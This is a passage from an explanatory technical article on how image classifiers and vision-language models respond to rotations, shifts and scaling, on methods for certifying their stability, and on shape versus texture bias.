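Under the same set of transformations, the CIFAR-10 network has an accuracy of 61% if the tester picks one at random and 3% if the tester looks for the worst one.

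Engstrom and colleagues also used the network's gradients to search for the worst angle and shift, but this lowered accuracy far less than ten random tries did. After 200 steps, ImageNet accuracy was 63.1%, hardly lower than after a single random try. The network's error rises and falls many times as the angle changes, so a gradient search gets stuck on a minor peak. A network may also fail at 8 degrees but classify the same image correctly at 12, so a tester who checks only the largest angle can miss failures at smaller ones.

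The team also tried to make the networks more robust. Adding random rotations and shifts to the training pictures raised worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 2.8% to 58.9%. On ImageNet the gain was under two points, and accuracy on upright pictures fell from 76.0% to 66.0%. Training on the worst of ten random transformations of each picture, the one with the largest error, worked better, giving 52.8% on ImageNet with no loss on upright pictures. The team also tried majority voting, in which the network classifies several randomly moved copies of a picture and the most frequent label is used. Voting alone raised the ordinary ImageNet network's worst-case accuracy from 31.4% to 40.2%, and combining it with worst-of-ten training raised it to 56.5%. On MNIST, however, voting lowered the ordinary network's worst-case accuracy from 26.0% to 18.8%.

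### Why one pixel can matter

A shift of up to 24 pixels, as in the ImageNet test, is easy to see. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, used changes that nobody would notice. They took 1,000 ImageNet pictures and tested six convolutional networks in four ways:

- They cut a random square out of the photograph, then cut it out again one pixel further along the diagonal.
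- They shrank the photograph until its shorter side was 100 pixels, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel.
- They did the same but filled the background with colours blended from the photograph.
- They left the small photograph in place and enlarged it by one pixel, for example from 100 to 101.

Even with single tries and no search for the worst case, the top label changed for almost 30% of the pictures in some of the tests. The results varied a lot with the training. One version of ResNet50 changed its answer on 6% of the cropped pictures and 20% of those on a black background. For another version, from a different software package, the figures were 14% and 29%.

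This is surprising in convolutional networks, because they apply the same filters everywhere in the picture. The cause is subsampling. At several stages, most networks keep only every second value of a grid to save computation. For example, the outputs of a filter that responds only to the centre of a wheel might be 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 along one row. Keeping every second value, starting with the first, gives 0, 0, 0, 0, which loses the filter's response to the wheel. If the wheel moves one pixel to the right, the outputs are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 and the network keeps 0, 0, 1, 0, so the later layers receive the response only after the shift.

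A network that subsamples is guaranteed to give the same answer only if the image shifts by a multiple of the network's total subsampling factor. For InceptionResNetV2, one of the networks in the study, that factor is 60 pixels both horizontally and vertically, so the guarantee covers one in 3,600 possible shifts. Azulay and Weiss also trained classifiers on the outputs of earlier layers. A one-pixel shift changed fewer than 5% of the answers from layers near the input, and this share rose with every stage of subsampling.

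Blurring first helps, as it does when shrinking a picture. A blur might spread the single 1 into 1, 4, 6, 4, 1. Keeping every second value then gives either 4, 4 or 1, 6, 1, depending on the position. Both add up to 8, so a final layer that sums the responses gets the same total. But networks also contain steps that suppress weak values. If the next step passes on only values above 5, the totals become 0 and 6, so blurring reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

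Vision transformers have no such series of filters, but they subsample the picture in one large step by cutting it into patches. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) describes worst-case tests of several vision transformers under small camera-like shifts and shifts by fractions of a pixel. A transformer redesigned to avoid errors from subsampling was more robust to both than the standard ones.

### Small shifts in larger models

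By 2024 many researchers expected training on billions of pictures to solve the problem. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, tested this on OpenCLIP, trained on two billion pictures paired with text, and DINOv2, trained on a very large unlabeled collection. They resized each photograph to 256 by 256 pixels and cropped a 224 by 224 square from it. Moving this square by one pixel removes a column of real scenery on one side and adds one on the other, much as turning a camera slightly would. They used 1,000 ImageNet pictures in which the object stays fully visible in every possible crop.

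The table gives the share of pictures whose label changed.

| Model | 1 pixel, random | 1 pixel, worst case | Up to 9 pixels, random | Up to 9 pixels, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5.5% | 13.6% | 8.4% | 30.2% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 2.1% | 5.7% | 3.7% | 14.4% |
| OpenCLIP | 5.6% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 34.8% |
| DINOv2 | 2.4% | 6.6% | 4.1% | 15.8% |

DINOv2 was about half as unstable as ResNet-50, but ConvNeXt-L, a modern convolutional network trained on ImageNet in the ordinary way, did slightly better, so a larger training set is not the only thing that helps. OpenCLIP may look somewhat worse than it is, because the researchers classified images with it by finding similar ones instead of training a final classification layer, and its accuracy was only 69%.

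Shifman and Weiss state in their summary that a one-pixel shift significantly changes the result for about 40% of pictures. This figure comes from a test in which the model had to find the most similar picture among 1,300 of the same class, and the worst one-pixel shift changed which picture ranked first. Among 1,300 pictures of golf balls, several will be almost equally similar, so a small change can easily alter which one ranks first. Reading the 40% as the rate of changed labels would overestimate that rate by a factor of three to six. The test is still relevant to programs that search for similar pictures.

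### Answers from multimodal assistants

Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, asked several general-purpose assistants questions with short answers, such as whether a picture contains two monarch butterflies. Moving that picture two pixels to the left changed Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer from yes to no.

They shifted pictures horizontally by 4 to 16 pixels, and cyclically, so whatever left the picture on one side reappeared on the other. They rotated pictures by 30 degrees in either direction and enlarged the frame so that nothing was cut off. For scaling, they shrank the picture to 90% and padded it back to its original size. The table shows how often a single try changed the answer.

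| Model | Translation | Rotation | Scaling with padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4% | 7% | 5% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 5% | 16% | 6% |
| InternVL | 5% | 12% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6% | 8% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7% | 8% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 8% | 8% |

Counted per picture, at least one of the shifts changed the answer for 11% to 19% of the pictures, depending on the model.

GPT-4o's answer changes equally often under three very different transformations. One explanation is that about 8% of the questions are so close to a tie that almost any disturbance changes the answer. The results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B support this explanation. It answered 79% of all questions correctly, but 88% of those on which no change to the picture altered its answer. Commercial models can also give different answers to identical requests, even with random sampling turned off. Sending the same unaltered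 picture several times would show how much of the 8% is unrelated to geometry.

The rate also depends on the kind of question and the kind of image. On another collection, shifts changed at least one of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers for 31% of pictures with counting questions and 14% with questions about the whole scene. Rotation changed answers for 26% of scanned documents and 14% of general pictures.

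A changed answer after rotation is not always an error, because the correct answer to a question like "Is the squirrel climbing up?" may change when the picture is turned. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore used a language model to separate questions that depend on orientation from those that don't, and rotated the pictures through a full circle in steps of 30 degrees. Answers changed more often for the questions that depend on orientation, as they should, but a considerable number also changed for questions like "Is the man wearing a gray suit?"

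In Wani and colleagues' tests, larger models sometimes changed their answers on more pictures than smaller ones did. The share of pictures with at least one changed answer was 38% for the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, 48% for the 4-billion version and 40% for the 8-billion version. In the Gemma 3 family, it was 47% for the smaller model and 67% for the larger one. These figures include answers changed by misleading text pasted onto the picture, which often affected large models more, so they don't show that large models are worse at handling affine changes.

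### Naming a rotated object and stating its angle

A model can recognise a dog in a rotated picture without being able to tell which way the picture has been turned. A perfectly invariant model gives the same output for a picture in all four orientations, so it can identify only one of them correctly and would score 25% on a test of angles.

In *RotBench*, Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) showed models photographs rotated counter-clockwise by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and asked them to choose the angle. The results below are for 50 photographs, and the models were not asked to reason step by step.

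| | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 41% | 81% | 59% |
| o3 | 100% | 45% | 70% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 50% | 72% | 40% |

GPT-5's scores for the two sideways positions average exactly 50%, as we would expect from a model that can tell that a picture is on its side but has to guess the direction. The other two models average close to 50%. Niu and colleagues partly worked around this problem for GPT-4o. They turned each picture by a further 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, asked for the angle each time, subtracted the extra turn and took a majority vote. Two of the four versions are always upright or upside down, positions the model identifies well. Accuracy rose from 65% to 88% for one sideways position and from 21% to 86% for the other.

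Later studies found similar gaps. In *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), nine open models detected an object's rotation 84% of the time on average, but scored only 39% when choosing a rough angle, where guessing would score 33%. People scored 89%. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) tests a third ability, predicting what a picture would show after a half turn. Many models could read both the upright and upside-down versions when they saw them, but could not predict the upside-down version from the upright one.

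In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) showed models two pictures and asked whether rotating the first could produce the second. GPT-5.2 correctly matched 99% of the rotated photographs, 85% of the rotated sketches and 70% of the rotated handwritten characters, which came from 50 scripts, many of them rare. The model therefore seems to rely partly on recognising the object, because a photograph of a guitar offers many more clues than an unfamiliar letter.

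The wording of the question strongly affects the scores. Qwen3-VL-8B recognised only 0.5% of the rotated photographs because it answered "no" to almost everything, including all the pairs that really were different. Qiu and colleagues report that models did better when asked whether both pictures contained the same object. So a low score on the rotation question is poor evidence that a model would misname a rotated guitar.

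### Which transformation does the most harm?

Rotation usually has the largest effect, but testers also tend to apply it more strongly than other transformations. *Performance degradation of ImageNet trained models by simple image transformations* (2022) reports the effect of each transformation separately, from a starting accuracy of about 78%.

| Change | Accuracy lost, in percentage points |
|---|---|
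| Rotation by 5° | 0.5 |
| Rotation by 10° | 1.2 to 1.4 |
| Rotation by 25° | 5.1 to 5.2 |
| Rotation by 45° | 12.4 to 12.6 |
| Rotation by 90° | 24.9 |
| Shift by 15% of the width | 1.3 to 1.4 |
| Shift by 15% of the height | 1.7 to 1.8 |
| Scaling to 80% | 1.4 |

Rotations in degrees and shifts in pixels can be roughly compared by how far they move the corners of a square picture. A rotation by 10 degrees moves them by 12% of the picture's width, scaling to 80% by 14%, and the shifts by 15%. Each of these lowered accuracy by between one and two points. In Engstrom and colleagues' grid, the largest rotation moved the corners by 37% of the width and the largest shift by about 11%, so rotation did more harm in that experiment partly because of the chosen ranges.

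Models also differ in which transformations affect them. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) tested a version of CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions, on 33,000 pictures with varied backgrounds. Its performance fell steeply when the object's size or the viewpoint changed or the picture was flipped vertically, but it fell little or not at all after the one rotation and the one shift tested. DINOv2, by contrast, was sensitive to rotation in *What DINO saw* (2026), where the task was to mark which parts of a picture belong to which object. Its overlap with the correct regions, on a scale from 0 to 1, stayed at 0.76 after a cyclic shift but dropped to 0.46 after a quarter turn.

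Averages also hide large differences between objects. *Studying Invariances of Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) found that rotation greatly reduced two older networks' confidence for most classes, but not for oranges, which look the same at any angle. For objects with mirror symmetry, confidence returned when the picture was upside down.

Robustness to one transformation does not guarantee robustness to another. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) describes a modification that made networks much more robust to shifts but did not help against rotation or scaling.

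Shear is the least studied of the four. Engstrom and colleagues used only shifts and rotations, Azulay and Weiss used only shifts and resizing, and neither Rosenfeld and colleagues nor Wani and colleagues included shear. Most of the numbers for shear come from testing tools, whose failure counts depend heavily on the tool's settings, and there is not yet a figure for shear like the one for a 10-degree rotation. CLIP does worse when the viewpoint changes, which hints that shear could do real harm, but shear matches a change of viewpoint only for flat scenes.

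### Borders, interpolation and centred objects

An altered picture usually has black corners, missing edges and slight blur. Engstrom and colleagues checked whether these side effects could explain their results. To test the effect of missing edges, they placed every picture on a larger black canvas, so that nothing could leave the frame, and trained new networks on these pictures. Worst-case accuracy on ImageNet was 15.4%, compared with 31.4% without the larger canvas. They concluded that the loss of content at the edges did not explain their results.

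This is true overall, but not for shifts on CIFAR-10. The worst shift lowered accuracy by 26 points when it could push part of the object out of the frame, but by only 8 on the black canvas. Most of the 26-point loss must have come from cropping or some other effect of the frame. Rotation on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy more with the canvas than without it.

They then filled the gaps with a mirror image of the picture instead of black. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under random changes rose from 60.8% to 66.4%, but worst-case accuracy fell from 8.1% to 5.4%, so black corners were not the main cause either. Black corners matter more once a network has been trained on them. A network trained on rotated pictures with black corners had a worst-case accuracy of 59.9% on such pictures and 40.6% when the corners were filled with a mirror image.

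Two kinds of test avoid padding and interpolation. Shifman and Weiss moved their crops by whole pixels within a larger photograph, so each crop contained only original pixels. Rotating a square image by 90 degrees only rearranges its pixels, yet it lowered accuracy on ImageNet by almost 25 points. Models can therefore fail without padding or interpolation, though these could still account for much of the small loss in accuracy from rotations of 5 or 10 degrees.

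One of Rosenfeld and colleagues' tests gives an idea of how often interpolation alone changes a model's answers. LLaVA-1.5 resizes every picture to 336 by 336 pixels, so a picture shrunk to 90% reaches the network at the usual size, only slightly less sharp. Shrinking the pictures this way changed 2% of the answers. When the researchers added padding, so that the objects were smaller in the frame, 5% changed.

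Photographers' habits explain more of these changes. Azulay and Weiss marked the eyes in ImageNet's pictures of Tibetan terriers and found that almost all were close-ups with the face near the centre. A network can learn to label such pictures correctly without learning to recognise a small terrier at the edge. To test this, they measured how closely each new picture resembled its ten nearest neighbours in the training collection. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the label of the most typical pictures, but it changed the label of the least typical ones nearly 30% of the time. Shrinking the photograph before placing it on a background also raised the failure rate, from about 10% near the network's standard input size to about 30% at 100 pixels.

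The effects of subsampling and centring combine. Subsampling makes the network's internal values change with every small shift, and training makes its answers robust to those changes only for the kinds of picture that are common in the training data.

### Do large rotations matter in practice?

For a program that sorts ordinary holiday photographs, there is a good argument that turning a picture by 45 or 90 degrees is an unfair test. People mostly hold cameras upright, a tilt of 5 degrees lowers the score by only half a point, and a network benefits from learning that the sky is usually at the top. Requiring invariance can also do harm, as it did with the ImageNet network that lost ten points on upright pictures.

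It is weaker for other uses. Many phones store a photograph sideways with a note about how to turn it, and software that ignores the note loads the image rotated by 90 degrees. Niu and colleagues mention cameras on robot arms and on athletes, which rotate all the time. In a picture taken straight down from an aircraft or a satellite, no direction is "up", and a car may point any way. Niu and colleagues removed such pictures, including a table seen from above, because even people could not tell how they had been turned. For an aerial system, a rotation by 90 degrees is as common as no rotation, so the average score over all angles is a better estimate of its accuracy than the score on a conventional test set.

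The objection doesn't apply to small shifts, which occur whenever a camera or an object moves. Suppose a camera takes 30 pictures per second and the scene moves by one pixel between them. At DINOv2's rate of 2.4% per random one-pixel shift, the label would change about 0.7 times per second on average, mostly in scenes that are hard to classify. These changes would hardly affect a program that averages its answers over a second of video, but they would affect an alarm that goes off at a single wrong label, for which the worst-case figure is the relevant one.

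## Can a model be proved stable over a whole range of transformations?

Yes, but so far this has been done only for fairly small networks or narrow ranges, unless we accept a small chance that the proof is wrong. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, proved that a small network labels 98 of 100 handwritten digits correctly when they are rotated by any angle from −30 to 30 degrees. For small colour photographs of 200 kinds of object, they proved this for only 18 of 100, and only for rotations of up to 5 degrees.

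### Between the tested angles

A network that labels a picture correctly when it is rotated by 10 and 11 degrees may still fail at 10.4. Testing every tenth of a degree still leaves infinitely many angles untested. Whole-pixel shifts, however, can all be tested, since shifts of up to 4 pixels in each direction give only 9 × 9 = 81 pictures. If the network labels all 81 correctly, this proves that it is stable for that picture over those shifts.

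A certificate is a proof that a model gives the same answer for one image over a whole range of transformations. For rotation, scaling and shear, that range contains infinitely many versions of the image. Because each certificate applies to only one original image, researchers report the share of test images that the model labels correctly and for which they found a certificate. A certificate can't show that the answer should stay the same. If a network labels a 6 as "6" at every angle up to 180 degrees, a certificate would prove that it gets the upside-down 6 wrong, since that should be read as a 9.

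A certification method is sound if it never certifies a picture on which the network's answer changes somewhere in the range. It is complete if it certifies every picture on which the answer doesn't change. A method that never certified anything would be sound but useless. Most practical methods are sound but incomplete, so when they fail to certify a picture, either the network's answer changes somewhere in the range or the method was too crude to prove that it doesn't.

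### Why rotation is harder to handle than noise

Bounded noise lets each pixel vary independently by up to a fixed amount, so the set of possible images has a simple, exact description. In a rotation, a single angle determines the brightness of every pixel, and the relationship is nonlinear because it involves sines, cosines and interpolation.

For example, take a black picture with a single white pixel at (10, 0), ten pixels from the centre, and rotate it by up to 6 degrees. The white dot moves towards (10, 1). On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), bilinear interpolation gives these values:

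| Angle | Brightness at (10, 0) | Brightness at (10, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2° | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| 4° | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| 6° | 0.00 | 0.90 |

The simplest way to describe these pictures is to give each pixel an interval. The first pixel ranges from 0 to 1, and the second from 0 to 0.95, which it reaches just before 6 degrees. But the intervals allow any combination of the two values, including some that no rotation in this range produces. Both pixels could be black, so the dot vanishes, or both could be nearly white, so there are two dots. A verifier that starts from the intervals must still prove that the network classifies both pictures correctly. If the label depends on the dot, the proof will fail even if the network classifies every real rotation correctly.

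### Straight lines instead of intervals

We can exclude many of these impossible pictures by bounding each pixel's brightness with linear functions of the angle. In the example, if θ is the angle in degrees, the brightness is at least 1 − 0.18θ at (10, 0) and at least 0.15θ at (10, 1). The two add up to at least 1 − 0.03θ, which is never below 0.82, so the dot can't vanish.

DeepG, which Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019) present in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, finds such lines automatically. They show how it works on one pixel of a handwritten digit, for rotations φ from 0 to 0.785 radians (45 degrees):

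1. DeepG calculates the pixel's brightness at a few random angles. At 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians, it is 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44.
2. It finds the line that stays below these points but as close to them as possible, here 1.07 − 0.9φ. This is not yet a valid lower bound. At φ = 0 the line gives 1.07, but brightness can't exceed 1.
3. It calculates how far the line could rise above the true curve anywhere in the range. The answer is 0.08, with a tolerance of 0.02, so DeepG lowers the line by 0.10 to 0.97 − 0.9φ.

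The last step extends the result from a few angles to all of them. It uses a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a quantity can change. If the gap between the line and the curve can change by at most 0.05 per degree, the gap at the middle of a 1-degree interval is within 0.025 of the gap anywhere else in that interval. DeepG keeps splitting the intervals with the worst bounds until the remaining error is small enough.

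DeepG then passes the lines to DeepPoly, an older verifier that carries linear bounds through the network layer by layer. This loses some accuracy because many neurons leave positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. If such a neuron's input lies between −1 and 3, the upper bound on its output is a straight line that rises from 0 at an input of −1 to 3 at an input of 3. At an input of 0, this line allows an output of 0.75, although the true output is 0. After the last layer, DeepPoly checks whether the lowest possible score for the correct label is above the highest possible score for every other label.

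Linear bounds certify many more images than intervals do. For shifts of up to 2 pixels in each direction, including fractions of a pixel, Balunović and colleagues certified none of the correctly labelled MNIST digits with intervals and 77% with DeepG's linear bounds. For rotations of up to 10 degrees on CIFAR-10, they certified 28.4% with intervals and 87.8% with DeepG.

### Limits from above and below

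A failed test proves that the network gets a picture wrong somewhere in the range, so its worst-case accuracy can't be higher than the share of pictures that pass every test. A certificate proves that the network gets a picture right across the whole range, which makes the share of pictures with certificates a lower limit. Engstrom and colleagues measured worst-case accuracy with tests, so their figures are all upper limits.

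Balunović and colleagues also attacked every picture with 100 random transformations. Their percentages for the CIFAR-10 rotation test imply that the network labelled 74 of 100 pictures correctly. DeepG certified 65 of these, and the random rotations made the network mislabel 8, which leaves one undecided. The network's worst-case accuracy on the 100 pictures is therefore 65% or 66%.

The limits can also be far apart. In one MNIST test that combined scaling by up to 5%, rotation by up to 5 degrees and small changes in contrast and brightness, the random attack found no failures, but DeepG certified only 34% of the correctly labelled pictures. For each of the other pictures, either the network is stable and DeepG couldn't prove it, or the network fails on a transformation that 100 random tries missed.

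### A vote over noisy copies

Linear bounds tend to become looser with every layer, which makes them hard to use on large networks. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) instead treats the network as a black box and uses randomised smoothing, which runs the network on many copies of a picture, each with random noise added, and returns the most frequent label. If one label wins clearly, a small change to the picture can't change the winner, because the original and the changed picture have largely the same noisy copies.

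The size of the change that the vote can withstand is

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ is the winner's share of the vote and p₂ the runner-up's. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies. With σ = 0.5 and shares of 90% and 10%, R is 0.64. This limits the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes. In a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, it would allow every value to change by only about 0.4 brightness levels out of 255. A rotation of even a degree usually changes a photograph by far more.

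Li and colleagues therefore run the vote at many closely spaced angles and prove that the picture at every angle in between is within R of the picture at one of these. For the proof, they rotate the picture to many finer angles, measure the differences and add an allowance for how much the picture could change between those finer angles. In one CIFAR-10 example, they use 556 main angles and 200 finer ones in each gap. The finer angles take little compute because they only require rotating the picture, whereas each main angle can require 10,000 runs of the network. They also black out everything outside the largest circle that fits in the picture, to avoid problems with empty corners.

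Their method was the first to certify a substantial share of full ImageNet pictures against any rotation within a range. For rotations of up to 30 degrees, they certified 30.4% of 500 pictures. Their strongest attacks lowered accuracy to 37.8%, so the true worst-case accuracy lies between these two figures. Because of the noise, the smoothed classifier labelled only 46.2% of the unrotated pictures correctly, compared with 74.4% for an ordinary network. The ordinary network scored 37.0% under the same kinds of attack, so smoothing provided a guarantee but added hardly any measured robustness.

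The guarantee is also probabilistic. It covers every angle, but the vote shares are estimated from a random sample, and Li and colleagues allow a 0.1% chance of error, so we should expect fewer than one false certificate in 500 pictures. A larger sample can reduce the chance of error, but Yuan and colleagues consider probabilistic guarantees undesirable for uses such as self-driving cars. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier, so anyone relying on it has to run the vote on every picture they classify.

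### Certificates for generated pictures

Yuan and colleagues' method, GCERT, avoids the curved functions by using a generative model, which turns a list of numbers, called a latent point, into a picture. The team trains the model so that moving the latent point along a straight line rotates the object smoothly and changes nothing else. All the rotated pictures then correspond to one line segment. GCERT treats the generative model and the classifier as a single network that takes this segment as its input.

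If both parts use only piecewise linear operations, every layer turns a straight segment into a chain of straight segments, which a computer can calculate exactly. The scores change linearly along each segment, so checking its two ends is enough. If the score for "3" is higher than the score for "8" by 2.0 at one end and by 0.5 at the other, it is higher everywhere in between. For the generator's pictures, the method is therefore sound and complete. Certifying one digit took less than 4 seconds.

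The paper describes GCERT's representation of the possible pictures as around 60% tighter than the previous best. For rotations of up to 30 degrees, the average gap between a pixel's lower and upper bounds was 0.120 with DeepG and 0.075 with GCERT. That makes GCERT's gap about 38% narrower than DeepG's. The 60% figure matches how much wider DeepG's gap is than GCERT's.

Narrower bounds are only an improvement if they still include every real rotation, and GCERT's guarantee covers the pictures its generator makes rather than those the rotation formula produces. The generator may not even reproduce the original picture exactly. To check the rotations, Yuan and colleagues drew the smallest rectangle around the object and measured its angle at random points along the segment. All 10,000 checks passed, but they didn't test the points between the samples, which a certificate is meant to cover.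 The rectangle also wouldn't reveal a change in the shape of a digit's strokes. GCERT is more useful for changes that have no formula, such as opening a person's eyes. For affine transformations, DeepG's wider bounds are safer because they come from the formula itself.

### The largest models and ranges

When Cohen and colleagues ran DeepG on an older processor, it took 40 minutes per CIFAR-10 picture for rotations of up to 10 degrees. They replaced its repeated searches with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once. Their version, Super-DeepG, certified the same share of pictures in 1.9 seconds each.

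A faster verifier can also certify more images, because it can divide the range into smaller pieces, in which each pixel's curve is almost straight. With 6-degree pieces, Super-DeepG certified 86% of MNIST digits for rotations of up to 30 degrees. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) raised this to 91% by fitting several joined lines to each curve instead of one. But with 1-degree pieces, Super-DeepG reached 98% in less time. The network labelled only 98% of the upright digits correctly, so no method could have certified more.

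The table gives the main results from Cohen and colleagues, with Li and colleagues' ImageNet result in the last row. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 64-by-64-pixel images. The network that Cohen and colleagues tested on it comes from a 2024 competition for verification tools and was not specially trained to handle geometric changes.

| Pictures | Classifier | Range | Correct when unaltered | Certified |
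|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2 convolutional layers | Rotation up to 30° | 98% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 convolutional layers | Rotation up to 10° | 74% | 65% |
| TinyImageNet | Competition network | Rotation up to 5° | 59% | 18% |
| TinyImageNet | Competition network | Scaling up to 2% | 59% | 36% |
| TinyImageNet | Competition network | Shear up to k = 0.02 | 59% | 48% |
| ImageNet | Smoothed network | Rotation up to 30° | 46% | 30% (probabilistic) |

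The range for shear is tiny. A shear with k = 0.02 slants a vertical line by about one degree, and DeepTest's mildest shear was five times as strong.

Balunović and colleagues certified larger networks over a smaller range. For rotations of up to 2 degrees on CIFAR-10, they certified 91.1% of the pictures that a network with 312,000 neurons labelled correctly. For a network with 558,000 neurons they certified 82.2%, but that network labelled only 40.2% of unaltered pictures correctly, and certifying each picture took almost half an hour. In *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022) made verification fast enough to use during training and were the first to verify a driving network against geometric changes. When Cohen and colleagues tried the same verifier on a CIFAR-10 network that hadn't been trained this way, it certified at most 23% of the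 pictures, compared with 65% for Super-DeepG.

None of these deterministic results covers a large vision transformer or a multimodal assistant. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*, examined 18 ImageNet classifiers, including transformers, by searching for the worst combination of transformations. Searches like this are closer to very thorough tests than to certificates, because they only use the network's outputs at the points they try. Any guarantee depends on a correct limit on how fast the scores can change between those points. Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation*, acknowledge that their search could in theory settle on the wrong minimum and declare a fragile network robust.

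*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, by Durand, Kouvaros and colleagues, extends the proofs to more realistic changes. It covers camera movement in three dimensions, which produces perspective changes that no affine transformation can reproduce.

A sound proof may not fully apply to the program people use. Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round the result of nearly every calculation. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, shows that the safety margin in one family of certificates doesn't cover these rounding errors, so the verifier has to account for them separately.

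## What is shape bias, and how strong is it in image models?

Shape bias is the tendency to recognise an object by its shape when its other features, chiefly its surface texture, suggest a different answer. In the best-known test, when people picked either the shape or the texture, they picked the shape 96% of the time. The figure for ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet, was 22%. Most newer models fall between the two, but the figures depend heavily on the test pictures and on how researchers count the answers.

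### From children to neural networks

The idea of shape bias comes from research on how children learn words. In *The Importance of Shape in Early Lexical Learning* (1988), the psychologists Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones showed two-year-olds, three-year-olds and adults an unfamiliar object and gave it a made-up name, such as "dax". They then asked which of several other objects was also a dax. Some had the same shape but a different size or surface, and others had a different shape. Children mostly chose the objects with the same shape, and this preference grew with age. It was weaker in young children when they only had to group objects that belonged together, without learning a new word.

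Such a bias helps a child because one example of a word fits many possible meanings. "Dax" could mean that object, anything wooden or anything small. A child who assumes that names go with shapes can ignore most of these possibilities.

Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, gave a similar task to Inception, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Each trial used three pictures, for example a silver tuning fork, a black tuning fork and a silver guitar capo (a clamp for the strings). The researchers used the network's internal values for the pictures to check whether the first object was closer to the one with the same shape or the one with the same colour. The object with the same shape was closer in 68% of trials with photographs of objects from the psychologists' own experiments, and in 97% of trials with pictures from the web.

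They then trained 15 copies of the network from different random starting values. The copies' shape bias on the psychologists' objects averaged 63%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The copies were almost equally accurate, so accuracy doesn't determine shape bias, even for a single design.

*Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues, 2018) questioned whether convolutional networks have an inherent shape bias. It tested them on negatives, in which every brightness value v becomes 255 − v. A white swan on dark water becomes a dark swan on pale water, but its outline stays the same. Networks that did equally well on ordinary pictures differed greatly on negatives. *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (Hosseini and Poovendran, 2018) searched for colour changes to CIFAR-10 pictures that caused errors. The accuracy of one network, VGG16, fell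 to 5.7%. That is a worst-case figure, so a single random colour change would lower accuracy much less.

These failures show that the networks depended on colour or brightness, but the networks may still have learned something about shape. People also find it hard to recognise familiar faces in photographic negatives, even though negatives preserve every contour.

### A cat with elephant skin

Ritter and colleagues compared shape with colour, so their high figures don't show whether networks rely more on shape or texture. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* with cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another. They started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories, and 48 pictures of textures, three for each category. For example, the texture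 for an elephant was a patch of skin, and the texture for a bottle was many bottles together. The team used only pictures that four standard networks all labelled correctly.

To combine two pictures, they used style transfer, which relies on the filters of a trained convolutional network:

1. Run the network on the object photograph and record the filters' outputs at each position. These capture the layout.
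2. Run it on the texture picture. For each pair of filters, multiply their outputs at every position and add up the products. The resulting table of sums is called a Gram matrix.
3. Adjust the pixels of a new picture, little by little, until its layout resembles that of the photograph and its Gram matrix resembles that of the texture.

The Gram matrix captures texture because it records which patterns occur together but not where. Suppose one filter's outputs at three positions are 1, 0 and 2, and another's are 3, 1 and 0. The matrix entry for the two filters is the sum of the products, 1 × 3 + 0 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 3. If we reorder the positions in the same way for both filters, the sum is still 3.

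Geirhos and colleagues made five images for each of the 256 combinations of shape and texture, or 1,280 in all. In 80 of these, both came from the same category, which left 1,200 with a real conflict. Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second, followed by visual noise, and then picked one of the 16 categories. Their instructions did not mention shape or texture. The score is

shape bias = shape decisions / (shape decisions + texture decisions)

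| Observer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

The networks also did much worse than people on black silhouettes and line drawings, but that result is harder to interpret because the networks were trained on photographs and may have struggled with an unfamiliar kind of picture. Cue-conflict images reduce this problem because they look more like photographs, although Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that many of them were hard for both people and networks to recognise.

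### What the formula leaves out

The formula excludes every image for which the classifier's answer matched neither the shape nor the texture. The counts below are invented examples for classifiers that choose among 16 categories on 1,200 cue-conflict images.

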